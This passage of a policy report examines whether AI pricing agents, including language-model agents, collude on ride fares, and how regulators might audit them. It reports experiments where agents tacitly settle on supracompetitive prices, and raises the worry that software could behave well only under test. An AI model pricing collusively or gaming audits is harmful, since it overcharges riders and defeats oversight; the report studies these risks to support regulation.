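In a thin market, a second operator may have only a few cars. Toft and colleagues tested this in Manhattan by dividing the 650 cars unequally. With equal fleets, both operators had a fare factor of 0.96. When one had 65 cars and the other 585, the small operator had a factor of 1.10 and the large one 0.93. The small operator's cars earned about $36 each in the hour, compared with $24 for the large operator's. A high fare from a small rival is therefore not a sign of collusion or exploitation, because an operator with so few cars can fill them at a high fare and gains nothing by charging less.

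The large operator's low fare is less likely to occur outside the simulation. Riders in the model divide evenly between the two companies when fares are equal, so an operator with nine tenths of the cars has to undercut its rival to fill them. Real riders would often prefer the larger fleet because its cars are closer. The large operator could charge more than its small rival and still get most of the bookings, particularly where the rival's nearest car is 20 minutes away.

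Toft and colleagues also varied riders' average wages between regions, from $10 to $30 an hour. Both operators moved empty cars from poorer to richer regions and raised their fares to profit from riders who would pay more. This follows from the assumption that a rider who earns $10 an hour is three times as sensitive to the fare as one who earns $30. The model also assumes that the alternative way to travel is equally good everywhere. If the poorer regions had no bus, their riders might keep paying even as fares rose, as the studies of ride-hail taxes suggest. The operators would then have a reason to keep some cars there and charge more.

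## Pricing experiments with language-model agents

Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can set a plausible price after a few lines of instructions because developers have already trained them on enormous amounts of text, including business advice and economics textbooks. Q-learning programs have to learn pricing from nothing.

### How a language model becomes a pricing agent

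A language model responds to a written prompt with more text and has no memory between prompts. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) made GPT-4 into a pricing agent by sending it a new prompt every round. Most later experiments copy their design.

The prompt contains the agent's goal of maximising long-run profit, the cost of one unit and a rough ceiling on the price. It lists both sellers' prices and the agent's own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds. It also includes the agent's notes from the previous round on its plans and what it has learned about the market. The agent writes out its reasoning, updates the notes and sets a price. A simulator then calculates how many customers each seller gets, and the next round begins.

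The market is the two-seller example used earlier, with a competitive price of 1.47 and a joint monopoly price of 1.92. The prompt omits the demand formula and the fact that the rival is also software, and the agents cannot message each other.

### High prices without instructions to collude

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that differed only in the last lines of the opening instruction. One, here called the profit prompt, again told the agent to avoid anything that undermines profitability. The other, the undercutting prompt, encouraged risky experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran the market 21 times with each prompt, for 300 rounds each time.

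Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. They averaged 1.69 with the undercutting prompt and were significantly higher with the profit prompt, sometimes above the monopoly price. The line about undercutting gave the model no new information, because agents with the profit prompt answered correctly when asked whether a lower price sells more. A company could therefore raise its prices through wording that nobody there thought important.

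In theory, sellers who care less about the future should collude less. To test this, Fish and colleagues changed the undercutting prompt to say that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. The average price stayed at 1.69, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. However, the instruction gave no discount rate, and even a very patient seller prefers its money sooner. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) told two agents to put no weight on future profit, and prices fell to 1.47, the competitive level.

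To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues split the agents' plans into 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned price wars, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, they reset finished runs to an early round, replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the model set the price again. The price was 0.039 higher on average, while sentences about undercutting made it 0.038 lower.

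The notes clearly influence the price, but 0.039 is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so concern about price wars probably explains only part of the result. Retaliation was also mild. When a rival's price was 0.10 lower in one round, an agent's price was about 0.01 lower in the next with the profit prompt, and only about 0.002 lower with the undercutting prompt. The agents may have been avoiding price wars that their rivals would not have started.

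### Results with other models

Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The average price was 1.79, about 70 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Two sellers both charging 1.79 would have a collusion index of 0.89, but the agents' average profit corresponds to an index of only 0.43. So in some rounds or runs, the two prices must have been far apart or far too high.

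Other models behaved very differently. Lee and Park tested nine families of models, but they calculated their collusion index from benchmark profits that do not fit this market. With the correct benchmarks, the median index falls from 1.14 to 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.54 to 0.27 for GPT-5. For a prompt that stressed competition, the same correction lowers GPT-5's median from 0.36 to 0.07, which is practically competitive. Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, priced below cost in most of its runs with that prompt. Lee and Park ran GPT-5 only five times per prompt and Claude three times, so the figures for those two models are rough.

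The result that most challenges the claim that language models collude comes from Keystone, a consultancy. Keystone used the same demand model as Fish and colleagues but ran the market for 3,000 rounds, ten times as long, with eight runs each for GPT-4o and o3-mini. The agents tried different prices, gradually lowered them and settled at the competitive level. The choice of models may explain this, but high prices may also be a temporary phase that outlasts shorter experiments. Keppo and colleagues could not have detected this, because they ended a run once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds.

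### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues used a freely available DeepSeek model and told each agent how heavily to weigh future profit. Two patient agents, which valued the next round's profit at 95 percent of this round's, settled at an average price of 1.80 across ten runs, 22 percent above the competitive price. The researchers then increased the number of patient agents.

The price increases all use 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, as their baseline. The competitive price is lower with more sellers, so recalculating the baseline from the same demand model for each number of sellers changes the results.

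| Patient agents | Average price | Published increase | Competitive price for that number | Increase over that price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% | 0.36 |

The index assumes that every seller charges the average price. With five sellers, prices never settled, so the index uses the lowest price in the final round, averaged across runs. The true average price was probably higher.

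Keppo and colleagues conclude that additional sellers weaken collusion. Collusion did weaken from three sellers to five, but three agents were worse for customers than two. The three agents reached exactly the joint monopoly price for three sellers, 2.00, though this match may be partly luck because 2.00 is also a round number. The corrected figures don't support the claim that five agents price almost competitively.

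### Does mixing agents bring prices down?

Real competitors are unlikely to use identical software. Keppo and colleagues therefore paired agents that differed in one respect at a time.

| Pair of agents | Average price | Above competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Patient and impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| One sees the rival's past prices, one does not | 1.58 | 7% |
| Language model and Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
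| Language model and Q-learner that is still learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Larger and smaller version of the same kind of model | 1.78 | 21% |

The language model and the Q-learner never settled on a common price within 1,000 rounds. The figures for this pairing are again for the lower of the two prices. The language model's written reasoning described holding its price steady to encourage cooperation, but the Q-learner kept jumping between prices, and the language model eventually lowered its price too.

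The Q-learners may have been poorly trained, though. Based on the published settings, each one tried only about 250 random prices, compared with about 250,000 in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment. Calvano and colleagues found that even well-trained programs lost most of their high profits at first when they were paired with a new partner.

Lee reached a less hopeful conclusion about mixing models. Lee put four sellers in each market and ran them on the cheapest current versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. In markets with only one model, the collusion index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. GPT's score was negative because its prices drifted far above the monopoly level, so riders in such a market would be worse off than under a cartel.

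| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average index of the same models unmixed | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 |

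Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than unmixed ones, but the market with all four models was clearly more competitive. Each market had 20 runs, so the results for individual pairs are uncertain.

Lee traces the pattern to opening prices. Gemini always started at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Both cut their prices quickly for about 30 rounds and then almost stopped reacting, even to a rival that had just undercut them. The market settled at the price reached by then, which tended to be higher when Gemini was present. A Gemini agent didn't profit from this as much as its rivals, because DeepSeek agents charged about 0.06 less and took some of its customers. Prices stayed high here because the agents had stopped responding, not because they punished price cuts.

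The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different mixes of agents. In Keppo and colleagues' study, prices fell when the agents had different goals, different information or different kinds of algorithm. Lee's agents were all language models with the same goal and the same information. Keppo and colleagues' closest match to that setup paired a larger model with a smaller one, and prices stayed high there too.

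Requiring competitors to buy their models from different companies would therefore be weak protection. A rival with a different goal helps more, such as a new robotaxi operator that wants to win riders quickly and cares little about this year's profit. Even then, the patient and impatient agents settled on prices 10 percent above the competitive level.

### What the agent sees

In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), two sellers offer identical products and the cheaper one wins every customer. Competition should push the price down almost to cost, and with most ordinary learning programs it does.

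Language-model agents that saw the full list of past prices, including the rival's, and set a new price every round kept prices high even in this market. Other agents received only a summary of past results every 25 rounds and gave a probability for each possible price. The simulator used these probabilities to draw prices for the next 25 rounds. When two of these agents competed, prices moved towards the competitive level.

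Bichler and colleagues suggest that agents given a raw list of prices can easily establish a shared high price and keep to it. An agent given a summary mostly looks for prices that were recently profitable, so a failed attempt at a high price makes it less likely to try one again. The two set-ups differ in several ways, so the comparison does not show which difference matters most.

A third pattern appeared when one agent saw raw prices and its rival couldn't see prices. The first agent set a high price, and the rival learned to charge a little less. The first agent sometimes cut its price briefly to win customers, then raised it again. Neither price settled, but both could stay above cost.

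Ride companies see all of their own bookings but only a sample of their rivals' fares, so a fare-setting agent would probably work from something closer to a summary. Keppo and colleagues' results also suggest that hidden prices help riders. A published formula, such as Waymo's in Las Vegas, removes some of that protection.

### Sellers that share one model

Two companies might also get their prices from the same language model. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses this case mathematically. In its setup, each seller charges either a high or a low price on the model's recommendation, and the provider periodically retrains the model based on which recommendations earned more.

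Suppose two sellers each earn 3 if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low price. If their prices differ, the high-priced seller earns 1.5 and the low-priced one 3.5. Each seller therefore earns more with the low price, whichever price the other charges.

If the model always gives both sellers the same answer, however, high recommendations earn 3 and low ones earn 2, so retraining makes the model recommend high prices more often. If the answers are unrelated and half of them are high, high recommendations earn 2.25 on average and low ones 2.75, so retraining makes it recommend high prices less often. When half the recommendations are high, retraining favors high prices only if the two sellers get the same answer more than two thirds of the time. Wu and Zeevi's sellers are misled in a similar way.

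Companies usually want consistent answers from pricing software, so they set the model to vary its output as little as possible. Cao and Hu show that this makes high prices more likely. Above a critical level of consistency, the market can settle at either high or low prices, depending on the model's initial tendency. If that tendency is strong enough towards high prices, retraining the model rarely and on large amounts of data makes it more likely to persist. The revised version, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* (2026), adds that using several providers, adding noise to recommendations or sometimes ignoring them moves the market towards competition.

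The theory's weak point is its assumption about retraining. Developers of general-purpose models train them on far more than two sellers' profits, and Fish and colleagues' queries were excluded from training. The theory better fits a specialist vendor, or a ride platform that sets fares for several driverless fleets and updates one program using all their results.

### Attempts to lower the prices

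Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the two-prompt experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit prompt again led to higher prices, but the effect was weaker than with GPT-4. Under that prompt, about three quarters of the runs ended above the competitive price and about 5 percent ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the competitive price.

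Garra then tried three remedies. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits, as a court might if it caught them overcharging, brought prices close to that level and left no significant difference between the prompts. Adding a seller that competed for customers had the strongest effect, pushing prices below the competitive benchmark for that market. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which outside enforcement also reduced collusion, but a ban written into the prompt did not.

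Both stronger remedies would be hard to apply to rides in a small town. Calculating damages requires knowing the competitive fare, which changes with the number of idle cars. An extra seller needs enough riders to pay for its cars, and the break-even example had too few riders for a second seller.

### Learning from a few trips a day

Bichler and colleagues tested several bandit learners, programs that learn only from the profit on prices they have charged. When every seller used an ordinary bandit learner, prices took between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle at the competitive level, with a median of about 600,000. Programs that used the rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned took about 10,000 rounds. In Lee's experiment, most language-model markets that settled did so within 30 rounds.

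The table converts these numbers into time for three places from earlier in the report. The last column assumes that each round lasts until riders in the town have taken 100 trips.

| Place | Trips a day | 600,000 rounds of one trip | 30 rounds of one trip | 30 rounds of 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rural area | 4 | 411 years | 8 days | 2 years |
| Grand Rapids, Minnesota | 32 | 51 years | 1 day | 3 months |
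| Innisfil, Ontario | 470 | 3.5 years | 1.5 hours | 6 days |

The last column is the more realistic one for language models. In the experiments, the agent learns almost exactly how many customers its price attracts in each round. Fish and colleagues added random changes in demand, but these moved total sales by only a few percent. With an average of four bookings a day, the daily count varies by about half through luck alone, and it takes around 100 bookings to bring that variation down to 10 percent.

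A language model could settle on a fare in Grand Rapids within a season, whereas a bandit learner would need decades. Slow learning protects small towns from learned collusion only as long as operators use software that starts with no prior knowledge. Operators have a reason to switch to language models. Bichler and colleagues found that these models earned more than ordinary programs by adapting while those programs were still learning. The advantage largely disappeared against programs that made full use of the rival's prices.

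With so little data, the model's opening guess matters more. In four of Lee's 20 Gemini-only runs, all four sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00, where only about 7 percent of potential customers buy. The agents described this in their notes as stable cooperation, but they were earning less than half of the competitive profit. In a town, the same failure would leave a ride service that few people use, and the operator might blame a lack of demand.

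Keystone's result is also less reassuring in a small town. A company that changed its fares every five minutes would complete 3,000 rounds in about ten days, so a temporary period of high prices would hardly matter. At 100 trips a round, 3,000 rounds would take about 26 years in Grand Rapids.

Collusion requires at least two operators, and many small towns will have one at most. But a language model can find a high fare without a rival. Before their main experiments, Keppo and colleagues gave a single agent a monopoly without telling it the demand formula, and it came within 1 percent of the monopoly price. For riders without a bus or a car, monopoly pricing may be a bigger problem than collusion.

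### From these markets to rides

There seems to be no public evidence that any ride-hail or robotaxi operator sets fares with a language model. Companies in other industries have started using them for pricing, and Fish and colleagues mention Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods. A local taxi company that buys an off-the-shelf assistant may be more likely to do this first than Uber or Lyft, which have their own pricing systems and billions of past trips to train them on.

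The cost of running the model would not be much of an obstacle. At the list prices Lee gives, the text a model writes for one decision costs less than a tenth of a cent, though Bichler and colleagues consider a model call for every price too expensive for cheap goods.

The experiments also leave out most of what makes ride pricing difficult. A simulated seller can serve every customer it attracts, whereas a taxi company whose cars are all busy gains nothing by undercutting its rival. Each simulated seller sets one price for one product and faces the same decision every round. A ride company quotes fares for thousands of different trips, few of which recur often enough to give an agent 100 rounds of history.

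Waiting times could mislead an agent most. Suppose bookings fall on a Friday evening because the nearest car is 20 minutes away. An agent that sees only fares and bookings could easily conclude that the fare is too high and cut it, which could set off a wild goose chase. Giving the agent the number of idle cars and the average wait might prevent this mistake. Researchers could test language models in simulated cities like those of Toft and colleagues, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

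## Tests that could detect collusion or exploitation

An auditor cannot tell from a high fare alone whether it comes from scarcity, high costs, a lone seller's market power or coordination. Tests for collusion therefore use other evidence, such as how prices move over time, how many customers a seller would have gained by charging less, how its software reacts to a rival, or what a language model writes before it picks a price. Competition authorities already use the simplest of these tests, but nobody seems to have published results from applying any of them to ride fares.

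### Price screens

A screen is a statistical check that picks out markets for closer investigation. The OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022) divides screens into two kinds. Structural screens identify markets where collusion would be easy because they have few sellers, visible prices and customers who keep buying when prices rise. Behavioural screens detect common signs that sellers are already colluding, such as prices that rise and fall together without a change in costs or demand, prices that vary little or do not follow costs, and market shares that never change.

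Evidence for using price variance to detect collusion comes from cartels that investigators later exposed. Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues found that when a bid-rigging conspiracy collapsed, the average price fell by 16 percent and the standard deviation more than tripled. They then looked for groups of petrol stations with unusually steady prices around Louisville, Kentucky, between 1996 and 2002 and found none. The stations may have been competing, or the test may have missed collusion.

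Known cartels give a better test of the method. *Ex-Post Evaluation of Mean-Variance Cartel Filters* applied five screens to seven Brazilian fuel cartels, covering 14 combinations of place and fuel. At least two screens detected the cartel in only three of the 14. The official dates of the cartels may have been wrong, but trying other dates made little difference. Screens did better in electricity markets. *Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (2025) found that most screens had significantly different values in collusive and competitive periods.

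Screens also flag markets where no one is colluding. A working paper, *value of screening tools in cartel cases* (2023), gives the example of prices rising because sellers have left a market, which a screen cannot distinguish from the effect of a cartel. In a small town, one operator's departure could easily trigger a false positive.

False alarms matter most when collusion is rare. Suppose operators collude in 20 of 1,000 towns, and a screen flags 80 percent of those towns and 10 percent of the others. It flags 16 towns with collusion and 98 without it. If an authority investigated only towns flagged by two unrelated screens, it would investigate about 13 towns with collusion and 10 without it. *The value of screening tools in cartel cases* (Arve, Garcia Pires and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining screens for this reason. The gain would be smaller for rides, because a shortage of cars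 could set off several screens at once.

Brazil's fuel regulator treats it as a warning sign if the standard deviation of a town's prices stays at or below 1 percent of their average for 24 weeks. Ride fares would almost never vary that little. In New York, the more expensive of Uber and Lyft cost 14 percent more on average, so the standard deviation of the two fares was above 6 percent of their average. Yet two robotaxi companies that published similar fixed fare formulas would trigger the warning without colluding. The Brazilian data also include what stations pay for fuel, while ride markets have no public record of costs to compare with fares.

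Uber's and Lyft's fares can move together without coordination, so parallel fares are weak evidence of collusion unless the auditor knows how many cars were free.

*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) proposes a test that needs no data except two sellers' prices. It assumes that each company chooses the settings of its learning software, such as how much it experiments, and checks whether each choice could be the best reply to the other. Sellers fail if their prices have no random variation, because at least one company would profit from experimenting. They also fail if their price distributions differ, or if the distributions match but are far above the bottom of the price range. The test suits sellers that are alike, and Waymo and Tesla would fail it simply because their cars and costs differ.

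### What happens after a price cut

Another screen measures how prices recover after one seller cuts its price. A drop followed by a slow recovery is not enough to establish collusion, because programs can produce this pattern without colluding, as den Boer and colleagues showed.

Dorner suggests asking whether a seller gave up profit when it responded to a rival's price cut. Suppose both sellers charge 1.92 and one cuts its price to 1.66. If the cut lasts, the other's most profitable reply is about 1.55, so charging 1.55 is ordinary competition. Charging 1.30 would earn it about 0.23 a round instead of 0.30. A seller would accept the lower profit only to discourage future cuts, so a reply like this is much stronger evidence of collusion than the most profitable one.

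By this standard, the retaliation in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment looks mild. The most profitable one-round cut against a rival charging 1.78 is to about 1.61. If the researchers forced that cut, the other program's best reply was about 1.53. It charged 1.54, so it may have given up almost no profit by retaliating.

Dorner notes that mild responses can sometimes sustain high prices. An auditor may then have to look for a seller that does not cut its price even though a cut would clearly raise its profit, which is what the regret audit measures.

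### The regret audit

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) treats a seller as not colluding if it charges roughly the most profitable price, given what its rivals charge. The paper's audit uses the seller's own records to estimate its regret, meaning the extra profit it could have made by pricing differently. The auditor does not need the source code or the rivals' data, and a seller can pass regardless of what its rivals do.

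Suppose a ride company charges 18 and sells 20 rides, but would have sold 60 at 14 if its rivals' fares had stayed the same. It passes the test if each ride costs at least 12 to provide, because charging 14 would not have raised its profit.

| Cost per ride | Profit at 18 | Profit at 14 | Regret | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 240 | 480 | 240 | Fails |
| 12 | 120 | 120 | 0 | Passes |
| 13 | 100 | 60 | 0 | Passes |

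The auditor can set a range of believable costs instead of finding the exact one, and the seller passes if its regret is low for at least one cost in that range. In this example, a company with a true cost of 6 passes if the range extends to 12.

The figure of 60 rides is hard to estimate because the company did not charge those riders 14. The audit requires software that varies its prices at random and records the probability of each one. If the software quotes 14 to 5 percent of riders, each booking at 14 counts as 20 bookings. Averaged over many quotes, these weighted bookings give an unbiased estimate of what sales would have been if every rider had been quoted 14.

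The audit also checks each price separately. For the times the seller charged 18, for example, it checks whether another price would have earned more. A simpler test would compare the seller's whole record with one fixed price, but a colluding seller could pass it. Hartline, Long and Zhang give the example of a seller that can recognise customers who won't pay much. It offers them a low price and matches its rival's high price for everyone else. No single price would have earned more, so the simpler test finds no regret. Their test detects that the seller would have earned more by undercutting its rival whenever it charged the high price. Ride companies could similarly combine targeted discounts with high standard fares.

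Two companies' prices can rise and fall together without collusion. If both charge more on rainy evenings because more people want rides, each may be charging its own most profitable price.

### The 2025 refinement

The original method requires a seller to charge every possible price some of the time. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement. If the seller never charged a given price, the auditor assumes the seller would have sold as much at that price as at the next lower price it did charge. Since sales rarely rise with price, this overstates the sales the seller missed by not charging that price, which biases the audit against the seller.

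Suppose the ride company never charged 14 but sold 70 rides at 12. The auditor assumes it would also have sold 70 at 14, which raises the company's calculated regret from 240 to 320 if each ride costs it 6. If the company never charged less than 14, the auditor assumes that every rider would have booked at a lower price. A seller can avoid these assumptions by occasionally trying lower prices.

The same paper tests the effect of uncertainty about costs. Two Q-learning sellers had costs of 0.1 and 0.2, in units where no buyer would pay more than 1, and competed for a million rounds in each of 100 runs. Prices usually ended at 0.60 and 0.65, above the highest competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a limit of 0.006, the seller fails the audit if the auditor knows its cost but passes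 if the auditor allows for costs up to 0.3.

Hartline and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend investigating what costs are reasonable in the industry. They also suggest that companies selling pricing software could have to record the cost each customer enters.

The earlier two-seller example, in which a ride costs 1, shows roughly how accurate the auditor's cost estimate must be. If both sellers charge 1.70, the collusion index is 0.71, but they pass if the auditor estimates the cost at 1.26. If the estimate is 1.53, they pass even at the full monopoly price of 1.92.

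Ride costs are hard to measure that precisely. The audit needs the cost of one more ride, which was $6.60 in the hypothetical rural area, but an operator could argue for $31.60 by including a share of the car's cost in each ride. The audit also assumes a fixed cost, but on a busy night the cost of a ride includes the profit the operator gives up by not serving another rider, which changes by the hour.

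The test result also depends on how many cars a company has. In the worked example, a company with cars for only 30 rides would have earned 30 × 8 = 240 at a fare of 14, the same as it earned at 18, so its regret at a cost of 6 would be zero. An auditor would need to know how many cars were free before concluding that a lower fare would have earned more. A fleet operator could also pass the test by keeping cars in the depot, unless the audit covered the size of the fleet as well as the fares.

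### What passing or failing means

The audit tests whether a seller competes, not its motives, so a seller can fail without colluding. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, points out that a seller who sets a high price out of ignorance looks the same as one who does so to lead rivals to raise theirs. Hartline and colleagues think it acceptable that both fail, since good pricing software is easy to get and a company has no sound business reason to use bad software.

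Some high prices also pass the audit. In the example where a slow seller charges 1.64 and a fast one responds with 1.55, the fast seller has no regret. The slow seller's regret is about 0.017, or 7 percent of its profit, so it would pass a lenient audit too. When few riders compare apps, two sellers can charge 1.76 with no regret. Riders overpay in both cases, and requiring sellers to pass the audit would do little to prevent it.

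### Running the software in a test market

An auditor with copies of two ride companies' pricing software can force a price cut instead of waiting for one. The auditor would run both programs in a simulated city until fares settled, then make one program cut its fares. A second run, with the same riders and cars but no cut, would show which later changes the cut caused. A third run could reduce the other program's bookings by as much as the cut did, but with no fare cut. If the program responded in the same way, it might be reacting to lost business rather than punishing its rival.

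Calvano and colleagues did a simple version of this. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) proposes checking every situation instead of one price cut. The auditor stops both programs from learning and records the price each would charge after every possible pair of previous prices. The auditor then draws an arrow from each pair to the pair that would follow it, which gives a map of what the programs would do.

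Two programs choosing among three prices can produce nine price pairs. If the programs compete, all nine lead directly to the pair in which both charge the low price. In a typical collusive map, the programs settle at a high price, and seven of the other pairs lead first to the low price and then to the high one. The low price therefore acts as a punishment for almost every departure from the high price. The auditor measures how many routes pass through a single intermediate pair and how many pairs lead directly to the one where the programs settle. Neither measurement requires knowing costs, demand or the competitive price.

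Eschenbaum and Meylahn tested the measures on 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs with 15 prices each. The collusion index tended to be higher with more routes through a single point (a correlation of 0.67) and lower with more direct routes (−0.67). Each measure therefore accounts for a little under half of the variation in the index. Eschenbaum and Meylahn do not propose a cut-off above which a program counts as collusive.

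The method misses some collusion. Programs that punish a price cut by charging the low price forever look competitive, because most of the map leads to the low price. This hid a collusive price in 27 of the 28 solutions to the three-price game that the method classed as competitive, though learned programs seldom behaved this way. A bottleneck in the map can also have an innocent cause, such as a limit on how fast the software may change a fare.

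Testing how pricing software responds to every combination of prices is impractical for rides. Two sellers choosing among 15 prices each have 225 possible price pairs, but two ride operators choosing among five fares in each of ten districts have about 95 trillion combinations, before counting idle cars or the time of day. An auditor would have to test a sample and might miss the situations in which the software punishes a rival.

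The choice of rival also affects the result. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn paired programs that had learned together with ones they had not trained with, the average collusion index fell from 0.65 to 0.14. Testing Uber's software against a made-up competitor could therefore miss collusion that occurs only with Lyft's. Retraining the programs in the test market may not reproduce their original behavior. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that Q-learning sellers settle on high prices with a certain probability, so one competitive run is weak evidence of how the real programs turned out.

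Hartline and colleagues prefer records of real sales to test markets, partly because software might behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen's did in emissions tests. An auditor using a test market would at least have to check that the tested program is the one that sets real fares, and repeat the test when the company updates it.

### Reading an agent's reasoning

An auditor could search a language model's written reasoning for plans to avoid competition. To test whether this would work, Lee and Park compared what nine models wrote about their prices with what the models seemed to be responding to, judging by the prices they set.

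Honest reasoning did not ensure competitive pricing. One model accurately described what influenced its prices but still priced above the competitive level. The most collusive model openly described its intention to cooperate, which a reader could have caught, but it was less accurate about what drove its prices. An auditor who investigated only models with inaccurate reasoning could miss both.

Reading the reasoning that some pricing software writes takes little effort and may supply evidence of intent that price records don't contain. It cannot replace checks on prices and profits, as Lee and Park also conclude. It doesn't work on software that writes no reasoning, which probably includes most software that sets ride fares today.

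### Too few trips

Thin markets hinder the regret audit more than price screens. A price screen needs only quotes, which an auditor can request even when there are no riders, as outside researchers did with Uber. The regret audit needs data on who booked, so it depends on real riders.

Hartline and colleagues give a formula for the number of rounds that is enough for a reliable verdict:

T = ln(2k²/α) × 2(k × p/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

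Here k is the number of possible prices, p is the highest price, r is the regret the audit allows, α is the chance of a wrong verdict, and π is the lowest probability with which the seller charges any price it uses. The audit passes sellers with regret up to r and fails those with regret of 2r or more. In the usual example, two sellers charging the monopoly price have regret of about 0.07, so an audit meant to catch them would set r at 0.035. With five possible prices up to 2, each charged at least 10 percent of the time, and a 5 percent chance of error, the audit needs about 136 million rounds.

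That number comes from a worst-case guarantee, and a simpler experiment needs far fewer trips. Suppose an operator with a cost of 6 per ride alternates between fares of 18 and 14. The lower fare earns more only if it brings in over 1.5 times as many rides. If it brings in 1.75 times as many, about 700 trips are enough for the difference to be twice the typical random variation.

| Place | Trips a day | Worst-case guarantee | Two-fare experiment |
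|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan taxis | 200,000 | 2 years | A few minutes |
| Innisfil, Ontario | 470 | 800 years | 1 day |
| Grand Rapids, Minnesota | 32 | 12,000 years | 16 days |
| Invented rural area | 4 | 93,000 years | 4 months |

The guarantee column counts one round per trip, and the experiment column treats the listed trips as bookings at the higher fare. Counting people who saw a fare but did not book would shorten the guarantee times, but they would still be far too long for a small town. The experiment times are optimistic because they assume that all trips are alike and that demand stays the same from week to week. Even so, a town could run such an experiment in a season.

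The experiment would measure only how riders react within that season. Someone who has arranged a job or a hospital appointment around a high fare may take months to change, so the experiment could understate how many riders a permanent fare cut would attract, and therefore the operator's regret.

When records are too short, the regret audit adds a large margin for error and fails the seller. Hartline and colleagues intend this, because they think the seller should have to show that it competes. In a town with four trips a day, the rule would fail an honest operator every year, but if the authority had to prove the case instead, it would never catch a colluding one. An auditor could reduce the problem by combining the records of many similar towns where the same software sets fares, though an average over 100 towns could hide high fares in the few that have no bus.

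### A lone operator

In many small towns, there is no rival to collude with, and an operator perversely passes the regret audit by charging its most profitable fare. In the rural example where riders have few alternatives, that fare is $39.60, and the operator's regret at that fare is zero.

Suppose the operator instead charged $13.50, which would just cover the cost of the car if demand grew as the example assumes. It would earn about $100 a day before paying for the car, compared with $132 at a price of $39.60. Its regret would therefore be $32 a day, and an auditor using its true costs would fail it for charging too little.

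An auditor has to judge exploitation by comparing fares with the operator's costs or with fares in similar places. The average cost per trip depends on how many riders the fare attracts, so an auditor using costs would also need to test two fares to find out whether a lower one would fill the car.

Shared costs are another difficulty, because a national operator has to divide the cost of software, mapping and remote support among all its towns. If it assigned another $32 a day to this car, the car's profit would disappear from the accounts even if fares stayed the same. An auditor would need one rule for dividing these costs among all towns, so that the operator cannot shift them to towns where it has no rival.

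Auditors can also compare prices in similar places. Brazil's fuel regulator matches a suspect town with others in the same state by population, income, fuel sales and the number of cars and filling stations. For rides, the auditor would also have to match trips per car and empty driving, which explain most of the gap between city and rural fares. Towns with two operators are usually busier than towns with one, so good matches between them will be scarce. If the matched town also has only one operator, both towns' fares may be too high, and the comparison could miss the overcharging.

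Comparisons within a town avoid some of this. If one of two operators leaves, the other should carry more riders per car, which lowers its cost per trip. A rise in its fares would then be hard to explain by costs. A cartel screen might wrongly indicate collusion here, but the increase would still be evidence of market power.

An auditor could compare fares on routes that the same cars serve. If fares are higher on routes without a bus, after allowing for empty driving and waiting time, the operator is probably charging riders more because they lack alternatives.

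### The records an auditor would need

Fares alone are enough only for the simplest screens. The other tests need a fairly short list of additional data, and whether an authority can demand that data is a legal question.

| Records | What they should include | What they help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes and trips | Time, route, fare, discount, promised wait, and whether the rider booked | How many riders a lower fare would bring in |
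| Fare software | Probability of each fare, rivals' fares received, cost entered, and version in use | Regret, and whether a test copy matches the real program |
| Costs | Cost of each extra trip, daily cost of each car, and the rule for sharing central costs | Whether a high fare reflects cost |
| Vehicles | Location and status of each car every few minutes, including cars in the depot and why | Whether a shortage was real, and whether the operator caused it |

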